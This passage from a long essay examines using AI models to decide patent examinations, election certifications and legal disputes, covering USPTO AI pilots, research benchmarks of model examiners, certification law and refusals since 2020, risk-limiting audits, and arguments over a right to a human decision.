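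A model that searched well would relieve some of this pressure, and it could read far more prior art in an hour than any examiner. But the same pressure makes human review of the model's work less reliable. An examiner with a quota and a finished draft has little reason to spend ten hours looking for a document the model missed.

### The US office's AI tools

Examiners at the USPTO have had a tool called Similarity Search since at least 2022, according to IPWatchdog. It uses the text of an application to find related patents, so examiners don't have to rely on keywords alone. *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (Washington Technology, 2025) quotes an official as saying that examiners had used one AI tool almost 850,000 times in the year to February 2025. Examiners may use these tools often without finding them helpful. GAO reports that in the USPTO's fiscal 2023 surveys, examiners complained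 that the AI tools available at the time slowed examination.

In October 2025 the office began the Automated Search Pilot Program, or ASAP!, which sends AI search results to the applicant before an examiner reviews the application. The software uses the application's text and technical classification to search American and foreign patent documents. It lists up to ten of them by relevance, and the applicant doesn't have to respond. The joiner might learn of the 1998 bracket this way, and then narrow his claim or drop the application before paying a lawyer to argue for it.

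Few applicants have asked to join the USPTO's AI search pilot, although they have much to gain from an early search and the office waived the $450 fee. By 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, for a program with 3,200 places, and it extended the deadline to 1 June, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). In a comment under the article, someone who claimed to be an attorney in the pilot wrote that seven of the ten documents the search returned "missed the mark by miles" and the other three were barely relevant. Another commenter wrote that examiners had repeatedly told managers the AI search was ineffective. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, and the pilot's narrow eligibility rules may explain some of the low interest.

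None of this involved generative AI, the kind that writes text. According to *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), an account by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, officials said at a webinar on 29 April 2026 that patent examiners could not yet use it for official examination. Supervisors had been trying out an approved tool since the summer of 2025. The office planned small pilots over the following year in which a model would outline what a claim means, summarize the invention, analyse eligibility and match each part of a claim to passages in the prior art. For the joiner's bracket, this matching would put the painted line next to the words "level indicator", and that pairing already suggests a broad reading. Later tools might propose combinations of documents and draft reasons why a claim is obvious.

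The office attached four conditions, which Snell & Wilmer report as "not negotiable":

- Examiners remain the authors of record and make the final decision.
- Every suggestion from the AI must be traceable to a specific source.
- The tool must run in a secure, authorized environment.
- The system must be explainable and auditable.

The rule on sources would have caught the invented authorities in the Quebec award. It would help less with a faulty search, because an examiner can check every citation in a draft and still not learn that a more relevant document exists. The first condition keeps the examiner formally in charge, but she also needs enough time to disagree with the model.

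The office promised not to expand the pilots without clear evidence of better quality. The measures it named were time saved, the clarity of first office actions, changes in what applicants file after a final rejection, and examiners' satisfaction. None of these directly measures whether patents were wrongly granted, and all four could improve if a tool made examiners slightly too willing to grant them.

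Since then the trademark side of the office has moved faster than the patent side. USPTO's *Head of the class* reports that trademark examining attorneys got access on 1 July to Scout, the office's own language model, which can summarize, research and draft text. *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026) reports that the office's chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, said in September that another AI tool had summarized more than 100,000 applications for patent examiners. This seems to conflict with April's ban unless the office had relaxed it or does not count a summary as official examination. Stephens listed drafting office actions as a future possibility.

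The USPTO has been interested in AI drafting for some time. In June 2025 it asked vendors for information about AI tools for examination tasks, according to Filewrapper's *USPTO Seeking to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Assist with Patent Examination* (2025). Slides from one of the office's public webinars describe using AI to turn an examiner's notes on the prior art and the legal tests into a complete office action. That would take patent examination from level 2 to level 3.

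In October 2026 Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, argued for giving examiners AI agents, models that carry out several steps of a task on their own. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports him saying that with agents a review could take only a year, since an examiner could phone people and talk. He presumably meant that agents would free examiners to talk to applicants. The patent office's next request to vendors, posted on 1 December, was mainly about clerical work. *USPTO researching AI-driven patent publication modernization* (Will, 2026) reports that the request seeks AI that can convert text, tables and equations into publishable form.

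### The European Patent Office

The European Patent Office, which grants patents for most of Europe under the European Patent Convention, applies similar tests. It calls non-obviousness "inventive step" and usually examines it in a more structured way. The examiner picks the closest earlier document, here the 1998 bracket, and identifies what the claim adds, which is the bubble vial. She then works out what technical problem the vial solves, which is getting a shelf level without a separate tool. Finally, she asks whether a skilled person with that problem *would* have added the vial, not just whether he *could* have. The curtain rail solves the same problem in the same way, so the joiner would probably lose here too.

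These steps would be easier to check in a model's draft than a general conclusion that the bracket is obvious. But choosing the problem still takes judgment, and a badly chosen one can make the answer look inevitable.

A European examining division normally has three technical examiners. One usually does most of the examination, but all three make the decision, so two people who didn't write the draft have a chance to catch its errors. The European Patent Office already uses machine learning to help with translation, classification and search, but the European Patent Convention leaves the decision to the division.

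Anyone can file an opposition within nine months of a grant, arguing that the patent should never have been issued. A shelf manufacturer could bring the 1998 bracket to the patent office without waiting for a lawsuit. The United States has a similar nine-month procedure, called post-grant review, but its fees are much higher. Opposition makes a lenient examiner, whether human or model, less dangerous, but only if a competitor notices the patent in time and thinks opposing it is worth the effort.

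### Experiments with model examiners

Researchers have tested models on several parts of the examiner's job. In *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025), models read a claim and text from an earlier document that the examiner had cited, then predicted whether the claim was new. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did better than the human baseline. But the models did not have to search for the earlier document, as an examiner normally would.

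*PatRe* (2026) covers more of the process. It used 480 examination records and had models write both office actions and applicants' replies. It concluded that current models could not yet work as independent examiners, and that proprietary and open-source models differed notably.

The most realistic test so far includes the search for prior art. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel or Not?*, gave AI agents 1,000 American applications as originally filed and a collection of about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. For each application, the agents wrote their own queries, opened the documents that looked relevant and drafted an office action, which the researchers compared with the examiner's first office action.

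One score measured how often an agent's decision matched the examiner's. This score can mislead because American examiners reject most applications on the first round, so a program that always answered "reject" could do well. How well would depend on the share of rejections among the thousand cases. Even strong models had difficulty finding the prior art that examiners had cited, although the collection contained every cited document. An agent could reject the joiner's claim on the basis of two irrelevant patents and still receive full credit for the decision. Wang and colleagues warn that decision accuracy doesn't fully reflect the quality of an examination.

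The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. American examination files are public, and a granted patent lists the documents that the examiner cited. A model trained on the patent could recall the right references without searching. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026), which tests novelty decisions using the European office's search opinions, checked the largest openly indexed collection of training text for 100 of the patent claims it uses and found none. This is reassuring for models trained on that collection, but the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training text. A cleaner test would use only applications that became public after a model's training ended.

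Even with clean data, a high score would show only that a model agrees with past examiners, who make mistakes. If an examiner ran out of time and missed a 1998 patent that should have blocked the claim, a model that found it and rejected the claim would score lower than one that also missed it. By the office's own figures, about one patent in six fails at least one legal test, which suggests that this is a real problem. Past decisions are a reasonable guide to whether a model can do the job roughly as examiners do, but they can't show whether it does the job better.

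The Board's rulings on appeal are a better standard for testing a model in one respect, because several judges have read arguments from both sides. But they cover only rejections that applicants chose to fight, so a test based on them can't measure wrong grants. A more direct test would compare the model's decision on each application with the joint decision of several experienced examiners who had far more than 20 hours to examine it. That would be expensive, but an office considering letting a model decide hundreds of thousands of applications a year could afford a few hundred such cases.

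Examiners also differ from one another, and a model can reproduce the whole range. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) used one open model, Qwen3-235B, to simulate 14 examiners with different settings for traits such as strictness and seniority. Each decided the same 100 appealed cases. With every setting neutral, the model granted the patent or asked for an amendment 41.6% of the time. Raising strictness alone cut this to 8%. Across all the simulated examiners, the rate ranged from 7% to 99.5%.

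Part of this effect comes from the instructions, since the researchers told strict examiners to resolve doubts in favor of rejection, but its size is still striking. Their other main result is that at least one simulated examiner agreed with the Board in 99 of the 100 cases. This is less striking, because a group that ranges from almost always refusing to almost never refusing will usually include the Board's answer. Most of the disagreement was over obviousness, where the law leaves the most room for judgment.

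Whether the joiner gets his patent could therefore depend on a line in the model's instructions about how to treat doubtful cases. Human examiners also differ in their thresholds, and Jang and colleagues cite studies showing that grant rates vary widely between examiners. An office that used a model would have to choose one threshold or accept the model's default. Applicants would argue for a generous threshold, and the companies and customers who pay for bad patents would need someone to represent them.

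## Election certification

After an election, both sides watch the officials, whereas a patent examiner usually hears from only one side. The loser has a strong reason to look for mistakes. American law gives most of the difficult decisions to people other than the certifying officials. Election workers and boards judge doubtful ballots before certification, and courts hear accusations of fraud after it. Because the certifying officials have so little left to decide, their job can look ideal for a machine.

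### From closed polls to a final result

The details differ by state, but Georgia's procedure is fairly typical. After the polls close, each precinct reports how many people voted and how many votes each candidate received. County officials then begin the canvass, checking these returns and adding them up. They first compare the number of ballots in each precinct with the number of voters. Suppose 1,204 people checked in at a precinct but its scanner reports 1,206 ballots. A worker may have scanned two ballots twice, or forgotten to check two people in. Under Georgia law, an excess of votes over voters is a "palpable error", and the county must investigate it, recounting the precinct if necessary.

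Ballots of unclear validity take longer to process. The signature on a mail ballot's envelope may not look like the one on file. A voter whose name is missing from the precinct's list can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they find out whether she was entitled to vote. Many states give voters a few days to "cure" a ballot, for example by confirming that a doubtful signature is theirs.

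Once the canvass is finished, the county certifies the result. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls certification "procedurally important but substantively narrow", because it confirms only that the required steps have taken place. Georgia's counties must certify by 5 p.m. on the Monday after the election and send their results to the secretary of state, who certifies the statewide result. *It's official* (Tagami, 2026) reports that he certified the election of 3 November 2026 within three weeks.

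In Georgia, a losing candidate can seek a recount or contest the result in court only after certification (AJC, *Georgia appeals court rules election boards must certify results*, 2025). A recount tallies the same ballots again, while a contest is a lawsuit in which a judge can hear evidence of fraud, miscounting or votes by ineligible people. If the numbers change, the board certifies again. An official who refuses to certify because she suspects fraud therefore delays the contest in which a court could investigate it.

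Election boards sometimes correct their results. CP24's *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026) reports that a county board voted unanimously on 4 December to certify a state legislative race after a recount.

### Judging ballots and certifying totals

Deciding what a voter meant can take judgment. In a 2017 race for Virginia's House of Delegates, a recount put the Democrat Shelly Simonds one vote ahead of the Republican David Yancey. One voter had filled in the ovals for both and drawn a line through the one for Simonds. Officials had treated this as a vote for two candidates and did not count it. A three-judge court looked at the rest of the ballot, where the voter had chosen other Republicans, and counted the vote for Yancey. This tied the race at 11,608 votes each, and Yancey won when an official drew his name from a bowl.

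Comparing signatures requires judgment because nobody signs the same way twice. *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (Brinson Bell, 2024), North Carolina's guidance for a 2024 signature verification pilot, instructed county boards to start by presuming that the signature was the voter's. A board could reject it only if it differed in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects" from every signature on file and no reasonable explanation, such as age, illness or an uneven writing surface, accounted for the differences. To reject a signature, the board had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction.

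Courts have long separated decisions like these from the duty to report the totals. In *Riddell v. Grinstead*, a Kentucky case of 1913, the court reviewed earlier rulings on what a judge could order a canvassing board to do. A judge could order the board to open the envelope and tabulate the votes, but could not tell it how to decide disputed ballots. In one of those earlier cases, the board had to count a precinct's return that somebody claimed was forged, because it had no power to hear evidence on the question. In 1910, the New Mexico Supreme Court held that election judges could reject ballots only until the ballots went into the box. After that, their duties were purely ministerial and they had no discretion.

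Legislatures and courts deliberately removed officials' discretion to refuse election results. Miller and Wilder (2024) trace this rule to a time when that discretion had led to crises and fraud. If an official refuses to certify today, a court can issue a writ of mandamus, an order to perform a legal duty.

The rule has exceptions because some state boards have wider powers. In 2018, the Republican Mark Harris led by 905 votes in North Carolina's ninth congressional district, and an official who only checked the arithmetic would have certified him. The state board declined to certify the result and held a public hearing, where witnesses described how a political operative working for Harris had paid people to collect mail ballots illegally. The board then ordered a new election. The process was adjudication in Fuller's sense, with evidence and a chance to answer it.

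### Refusals to certify since 2020

Refusals to certify were rare before 2020. That November, the canvassing board of Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, split two to two along party lines on whether to certify the results. After hours of angry public comment, its two Republicans agreed to certify. President Trump phoned them that night, and the next day they tried to withdraw their votes, but it was too late. One of them had received threats for initially voting no.

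In 2022, the supervisors of Cochise County, Arizona, refused to meet to certify the general election. The secretary of state sued to force them to meet, according to the Brennan Center. A judge ordered them to meet the same day, and they certified the result.

At least 19 election board members in Georgia, nearly all Republicans, refused to certify results between 2020 and 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. None refused after Trump won the state in November 2024, so concern about procedures was probably not the only motive for the earlier refusals.

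The leading Georgia case began with Julie Adams, a Republican on the five-member election board of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. She voted against certifying the March 2024 presidential primary after asking for election documents and getting an answer she found inadequate. She abstained in May, then asked a court to declare that certifying was up to her.

In October 2024 Judge Robert McBurney of the Fulton County Superior Court ruled against Adams, holding in his *Final Order* that no board member may refuse to certify or abstain "under any circumstance". The statute tells officials who discover error or fraud to certify the votes "justly", and Adams's lawyers had argued that this word allowed them to leave out tainted precincts. McBurney thought it meant following the rest of the statute, which requires officials to count every vote, correct tabulation errors and report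 suspected fraud to the district attorney.

He also pointed out that a duty can be mandatory and still leave room for judgment. A Georgia police officer has to secure stray livestock but can decide how. Likewise, a board must investigate when a precinct has more votes than voters. It can choose how, but it can't miss the deadline even if it still has doubts.

While the case was pending, Georgia's State Election Board adopted rules that would have given officials much of what Adams wanted, including one that required a "reasonable inquiry" before certification. The state's Supreme Court struck down that rule and three others in June 2025 (AJC, *Georgia high court rejects election boards rules for hand counts and inquiries*, 2025). A month later, the Court of Appeals upheld the duty to certify in *Adams v. Fulton County et al* (Judge Pipkin, 2025). It also ruled that the right to examine documents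 arises only when there are more votes than voters or ballots, and covers only the precinct concerned.

The county commission then refused to reappoint Adams, and in October 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court heard arguments about whether the commission must accept the party's nominees, according to Wickert's *Battle over Fulton County election board reaches Georgia Supreme Court* (2026).

Refusals continued after the November 2026 midterms, when Republicans in six Colorado counties wouldn't sign the results (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). This didn't stop certification, because Colorado law requires signatures from only a majority of each county's canvass board. The secretary of state certified the statewide results on 27 November. Jefferson County's Republican chair said he had refused because he couldn't get an answer to a question he didn't specify.

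Boulder County's Republicans gave fuller reasons. They said the board couldn't verify who had handled the ballots, how workers had checked signatures or whether the software was secure. One of them, David Brown, complained that the board had to rely on assurances that amounted to "trust us", according to *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026). Brown said he had no evidence of wrongdoing.

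In Texas, a county Republican party sued to stop the state from certifying the election without a hand count of every paper ballot. It argued at first that AI, hackers and foreign powers could interfere with the voting systems. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 24 November, calling the argument "speculation layered on speculation" (Rivas, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*). The plaintiffs had not shown that any such interference had harmed them.

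### Signature software and other AI in election offices

Signature-matching software comes closer than any other AI to deciding whether a vote counts. It measures features such as the shape and slant of the writing in two signature images and calculates how similar they are. A setting determines how similar they must be to count as a match. The software is much narrower than a language model, since it can't read a statute or give reasons.

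North Carolina tested signature-matching software in ten counties on mail ballots from its March 2024 primary, without letting the results affect which votes counted. If the software found a match, the county accepted the signature without further review. If it didn't, the county board compared the signatures in a public meeting. The software flagged 239 of 2,235 ballots, but only six of those also failed the manual review, according to Carolina Public Press. If the software had made the final decision, about one in ten voters would have lost a vote that human reviewers considered valid.

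The errors didn't affect all voters equally. Rowan County's elections director said that the voters whose ballots needed a second look were 67 years old on average, and that their handwriting had often become shakier. The software also had trouble comparing ink signatures with ones made on electronic pads at the motor vehicle office. Some people had written outside the signature box. The machines arrived in June, three months after the primary, and had trouble reading the barcodes on the envelopes. The trial cost more than $450,000, or about $200 per ballot, although most of the money went to equipment.

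These figures cover only false alarms. Nobody reviewed the signatures that the software accepted, so the trial couldn't measure how many forgeries the software would miss. A county could reduce false alarms by loosening the match setting, but it wouldn't know how many more forgeries it was letting through. To find out, it would need to test the software on signatures already known to be forged.

Election offices also use software to compare voter lists with other records to find people who have moved, died or registered twice. Such comparisons can easily go wrong, even when people make them. Jason Frazier, the other nominee in the Fulton County dispute, challenged nearly 10,000 registrations as possible duplicates or wrong addresses. The county found the vast majority legitimate. Many of the suspicious addresses were college dormitories or new apartment buildings, and others contained typing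 errors. A program working from the same lists could make the same mistakes much faster.

No jurisdiction appears to let a language model certify an election. In election administration, language models are mostly useful for office work, such as drafting public notices, translating instructions and preparing training material for poll workers. A mistake in this work can still do harm, for instance by sending voters to the wrong polling place, but it doesn't change how officials count the ballots.

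### The case for a model certifier

The best argument for using a model is that nobody can threaten it or appeal to its party loyalty, since it has no family or political career to protect. The officials in Wayne County faced a furious public and a call from the president within a single day. A model would also meet the deadline, and it could apply the same checks whichever party had won.

The people who run the model would still be exposed to threats and other pressure. Somebody has to write its instructions, choose the documents it sees and publish its output, and anyone who wants to change the result could threaten that person instead. The company that provides the model, or a government with power over that company, could also influence the result. A county board at least has several members, usually from both parties, who watch one another.

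The problem a model would solve is also smaller than the refusals suggest. In Colorado the other board members outvoted the objectors, and in Arizona a court order ended the refusal. Delay still costs money and makes people doubt a correct result, but a state can limit it without AI by letting state officials certify when a county misses its deadline.

If the duty is ministerial, a fixed checklist is enough. Every precinct must have reported, the precinct totals must add up to the county total, and the county must have investigated any precinct with more votes than voters. An ordinary program can check the numbers and give the same answer each time, so a language model, whose answers can vary from run to run, would be a strange choice for a task with only one permitted outcome.

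A model allowed to read the whole file and withhold certification when something looked wrong could do more than a checklist, but it would bring back the "reasonable inquiry" that Georgia's Supreme Court rejected. Protect Democracy's *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026) notes that for more than a century, state laws have given officials no option to refuse certification. Giving a model that option would undo this rule, and the model's lack of party affiliation would hardly matter to voters.

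Models could be more helpful with the disputed ballots, where judgment is unavoidable. A model that can read images might have detected that the Virginia voter supported other Republicans. However, the candidate who lost by that ballot would want to see it and other ballots the model had treated the same way. Her lawyers could argue about a crossed-out oval in front of a judge, but they would find it much harder to contest an explanation written by the model, because it might not describe how the model reached its answer.

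### Checking a result without trusting the software

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem long before language models, because most American ballots go through scanners that voters can't inspect. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a standard called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected change or error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A touchscreen that stores votes only in its memory fails, since a bug could alter the votes and leave nothing to compare them with. A scanner that reads paper ballots can pass even if its software contains errors, because people can discover them by counting the paper.

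Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably without special technical knowledge. Two voters had challenged the use of electronic voting machines in the 2005 federal election, and the court found that these machines made such checks impossible. It let the election stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned. A language model that certified results would have trouble meeting the court's standard, since even experts can't fully trace how it reaches an answer.

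Paper ballots make it possible to check the reported result, but counting all of them by hand is slow. A risk-limiting audit usually needs only a sample. Officials draw ballots at random until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will accept a wrong winner, so an audit with a 5% limit would correct a wrong result at least 95% of the time.

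One version, the ballot-polling audit, needs only the reported result from the scanners. Suppose Adeyemi reportedly beat Brandt by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with a score of 1. Each time they draw a ballot for Adeyemi, they multiply the score by 1.1, which is 55% divided by 50%. For each Brandt ballot, they multiply it by 0.9. They stop when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

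If the reported result is right, a hundred ballots will contain about 55 for Adeyemi and 45 for Brandt, which raises the score by a factor of about 1.65. The score reaches 20 after about 600 ballots. If the race was really a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally likely, and the score stays the same on average, since the average of 1.1 and 0.9 is 1. It could still reach 20 by luck, but the chance is at most 1 in 20. If Brandt really won, the chance is even smaller.

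The average number of ballots needed is approximately

2 ln(1/α) / m²

where α is the risk limit, m is the winner's margin as a fraction of the votes, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 5% limit, 2 ln(1/α) is about 6. A margin of ten points, or 0.10, therefore requires about 600 ballots, while a margin of two points requires about 15,000. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample becomes a large part of it. When a race is very close, it's simpler to count every ballot.

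A candidate can check most of this without trusting the election board, the scanner company or a model to be honest. Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice in public to help choose the sample, after the counties have committed to their results. The candidate's observers can watch the roll, work out which ballots it selects, look at those ballots and repeat the multiplication. If they find a mistake, they can point to the ballot.

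She must still believe that the paper is complete and that nobody has tampered with it, so records of who handled the ballots still matter. An audit also can't establish whether a voter was eligible or a signature was genuine. The Boulder Republicans were right that these questions lie outside the audit, although other officials check them earlier and a court can examine them if the election is contested.

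Colorado's audit found no discrepancies in 2026, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). The audit compares each sampled ballot with the scanner's record of that ballot, which requires a far smaller sample than ballot polling. With a 5% risk limit and no errors in the sample, it needs about 60 ballots for a ten-point margin and about 300 for a two-point margin.

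The Boulder Republicans also complained that the audit covered only races won by wide margins. If it did, their complaint was reasonable, because a sample large enough to confirm a ten-point win provides much weaker evidence about a two-point win on the same ballots. The sample would probably reveal a scanner that misread ballots everywhere, but it could miss a smaller error that changed the winner of a close race. Colorado automatically recounts only the very closest races, and a two-point race isn't close enough to qualify. The state could audit such races too, which in most cases would mean pulling a few hundred more ballots.

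## The argument for a model as final arbiter and the right to a human decision

In election certification, the case for a model is weak because officials have so little to decide. It is stronger where decisions take judgment and people wait months for them, as in many contract disputes and patent applications. The argument has five premises:

1. Human deciders are slow, costly and inconsistent.
2. A model can match them on accuracy.
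3. A model has no personal stake in the result.
4. People can find and correct a model's mistakes.
5. Someone still answers for the model's decisions.

The conclusion is that the model should decide.

Most of this argument is empirical. Researchers can measure how long humans take, how often they disagree and how often a model gets the right answer, provided someone can say what the right answer is. They can also test whether people catch a model's mistakes. A model has no career or bank balance to protect, but it could still favour one kind of party, so its impartiality needs testing too. Who is responsible for a decision is mainly a legal choice, since a legislature could make an agency or a vendor liable. The conclusion also depends on the moral claim that institutions should choose deciders only by their results, and someone who accepts all five premises can still reject that claim.

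### Noise and delay

If ten arbitrators read the café owner's email, some would probably find that it reported a defect and others wouldn't. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise". At one insurance company, underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected any two prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

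The book separates noise from bias, which is the average error. Noise is the spread of the judgments around their own average, measured as a standard deviation. Together they make up the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a joiner owes a customer $3,000 for badly fitted shelves. Half of all arbitrators would award the customer $2,000 and the other half $4,000. They are right on average, so their bias is zero, but no customer gets the right amount. Their noise is $1,000 and their mean squared error is 1,000,000. A model that always awards $2,500 has a bias of $500, no noise and a mean squared error of 250,000, though real models also have some noise. The model's total error is smaller, but all of its errors favour joiners, and customers could fairly object to that.

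Sentencing in American courts is an example with higher stakes. Federal sentencing guidelines bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, as the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) reports in *A Right to a Human Decision*. One study he cites found that being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Huq notes that a difference doesn't by itself prove that either sentence was wrong. Even so, the chance assignment of a judge is a poor reason for someone to spend six more months in prison.

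Delay is an injustice too, because a correct ruling can come too late to help. A joiner who waits a year for $4,800 may have to borrow to buy timber, and a worker who eventually wins her unemployment benefits may have lost her flat by then. People with little money are least able to wait, so they are under the most pressure to settle for less than they are owed.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for ruling on unemployment claims from three hours to five minutes. A model would recommend a decision based on the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee would sign or revise it. Ehrlich (2026) writes in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that the pull of such savings is "likely irresistible" for overburdened courts. But much of the time saved in Nevada is presumably time that referees now spend thinking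 about the claim. Disagreeing with the model would also take more work than signing, because the referee would have to revise the document and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Claimants would wait less, but they would risk having nobody properly consider what they said.

### Volokh's test of persuasion

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, wrote the most developed defence of AI judges several years before models could draft a usable ruling. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) argues that people should evaluate an AI judge by its written opinions, not by how it produces them. In the contest Volokh proposes, a program and perhaps ten average human judges decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's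 do. It doesn't have to beat the best judges, because courts can't put them in every courtroom.

Volokh chose persuasion as the test because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, but an evaluator can at least say whether an opinion convinced her. He thinks it would be odd to call a judge bad at judging when its rulings keep convincing you. For questions of fact, he proposes a different test that uses recorded testimony from cases in which the organizers already know the truth.

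A program that did well would earn what Volokh calls the "AI Promotion". It would first draft opinions for human judges. If they almost never had to revise its drafts, and it also won the blind contest, the court would let it decide alone, much as a law firm promotes an associate and stops checking every brief. This is the step from level 3 to level 4 or 5 on the delegation scale. Most of the evidence for that step has to come from the blind contest, because automation bias could also explain why judges rarely revise a draft.

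Volokh's program would write the best opinion it could for each possible result and then choose the one it rated most persuasive. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can argue for opposite results without any obvious flaw. The contest's panel might therefore be convinced by a ruling for the joiner when a ruling for the café owner might have convinced it just as well. The organizers could reduce this problem by showing evaluators the best opinion for each side. They would also have to give evaluators the full record and time to check citations, since invented authorities like those in the Quebec award can look real.

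Volokh's argument is strongest on prejudice. Testers can give a model the same case twice, changing only a witness's race, and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do this reliably with a human judge, who would remember the first case. A model can have prejudices its designers never intended, but they are easier to look for than a human judge's.

Volokh expected models to be tried first in arbitration, because businesses could agree to use one long before the public would accept one in court. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results, then endorse a model that reached those results. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, defend AI arbitration under American law on the basis of contractual autonomy. They want people to assess its ethics in light of the technology's strengths and the parties' voluntary choice to arbitrate. Justifying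 a model by consent requires less of it than Volokh's contest does, since two firms might sensibly accept a slightly less accurate arbitrator for a much lower fee. But their agreement can't justify letting a model decide matters for people who never agreed, such as the competitors bound by a patent or the voters in an election.

Kieffaber (2026) would give a model far more power. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, he imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. He thinks textualists, who want judges to apply a law's words as written, have to welcome this. Judge.AI would also give advisory opinions, so people could learn how it would apply the law to them before they acted. With this system, the café owner could have asked on the ninth day whether her email counted as reporting a defect, and still had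 five days to send a clearer one. The answer would help her only if the same version of the model later decided the dispute.

Critics deny that flaws in human judgment justify handing decisions to machines. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that proponents underestimate how complex these decisions are. Volokh would reply that a panel can score opinions for compassion as well as legal skill. This answers the objection if it concerns the quality of the rulings, but some people think they are owed a human decider however good the rulings are.

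### Grounds for a right to a human decision

European law already recognizes a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when someone has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a computer-generated risk score could not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

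Huq examines the main justifications for a general right to a human decision and finds none of them sufficient. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that has sound training data and meets the industry's usual performance standards. But he was writing about tools that predict outcomes such as reoffending, and he thought machines unsuited to deciding questions with an ethical or other normative component, including many that courts now decide. Whether a vague email gave the joiner fair warning is such a question, so Huq's article supports a model arbitrator less than its conclusion might suggest.

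*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2022) quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that legal procedure shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Huq tests this idea on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check confused her record. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into it.

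Huq replies that people whose claims the system had correctly refused would also ask for human review, not only people like Catherine Taylor. Those with money and education would probably ask most often. Reviewers would also make new mistakes. When probation officers in one study overrode a risk-assessment tool, the predictions became less accurate overall. Huq would rather repair the faulty system than add a person to check each result.

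This is a good reply if the aim is to reduce errors, but Taylor could still complain that nobody had let her answer, even if the error rate had been lower. Unlike older prediction tools, a language model could give her that chance, because it can read her explanation and respond to it. Testers would have to check that it responded to her reasons, since judge models sometimes give in to persistence alone. If it passed, the remaining objection would be that a model can process an argument without understanding it. That may be true, but a party who gets a careful answer to every point has received most of what a hearing should provide, and more than some human tribunals offer.

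Huq doubts that a human decider always shows more respect for people's dignity. Someone applying for welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her in that sense. This is plausible, but it concerns how the applicant feels. On another view, officials who use force on citizens owe them a justification in person, even if the meeting is embarrassing. A related claim is that the state's moral authority depends on citizens taking part in legal processes. Huq doesn't find this claim compelling, but he admits that he may have no complete answer to it.

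Dignity also depends on how an institution treats other people. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a system in which elites get human decisions and everyone else gets automated ones. If an arbitration company gave large builders a retired judge and the joiner a model, the joiner could reasonably feel insulted even if the model made fewer mistakes. Using the model for everyone's disputes would avoid this insult.

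**Mercy.** A human can decide not to apply a rule in full because the result would be too harsh. Huq thinks this can't support a right to a human decision, since nobody is entitled to mercy. A prisoner might answer that she claims only the right to ask someone who has the power to grant it. Volokh answers that people want merciful judgments more than merciful judges, and that a blind panel could find a model's judgments more merciful. Either way, mercy matters much more in criminal sentencing than in the three settings here. An arbitrator has no general power to forgive a debt, an examiner can't grant a patent out of pity, and an election board has to certify the candidate who got the most votes.

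**Shared exposure to the law.** A human judge who gives the police wide powers to search homes also exposes their own home to search. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), which argues against AI judges, cites an article by the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that calls this "role-reversible" judgment. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, doubt that an AI judge can really follow the rules it applies, because it has had no childhood or adult life among the people whose rules they are. Volokh replies that how a judge arrives at an opinion doesn't matter if expert readers find the opinion consistent with the law.

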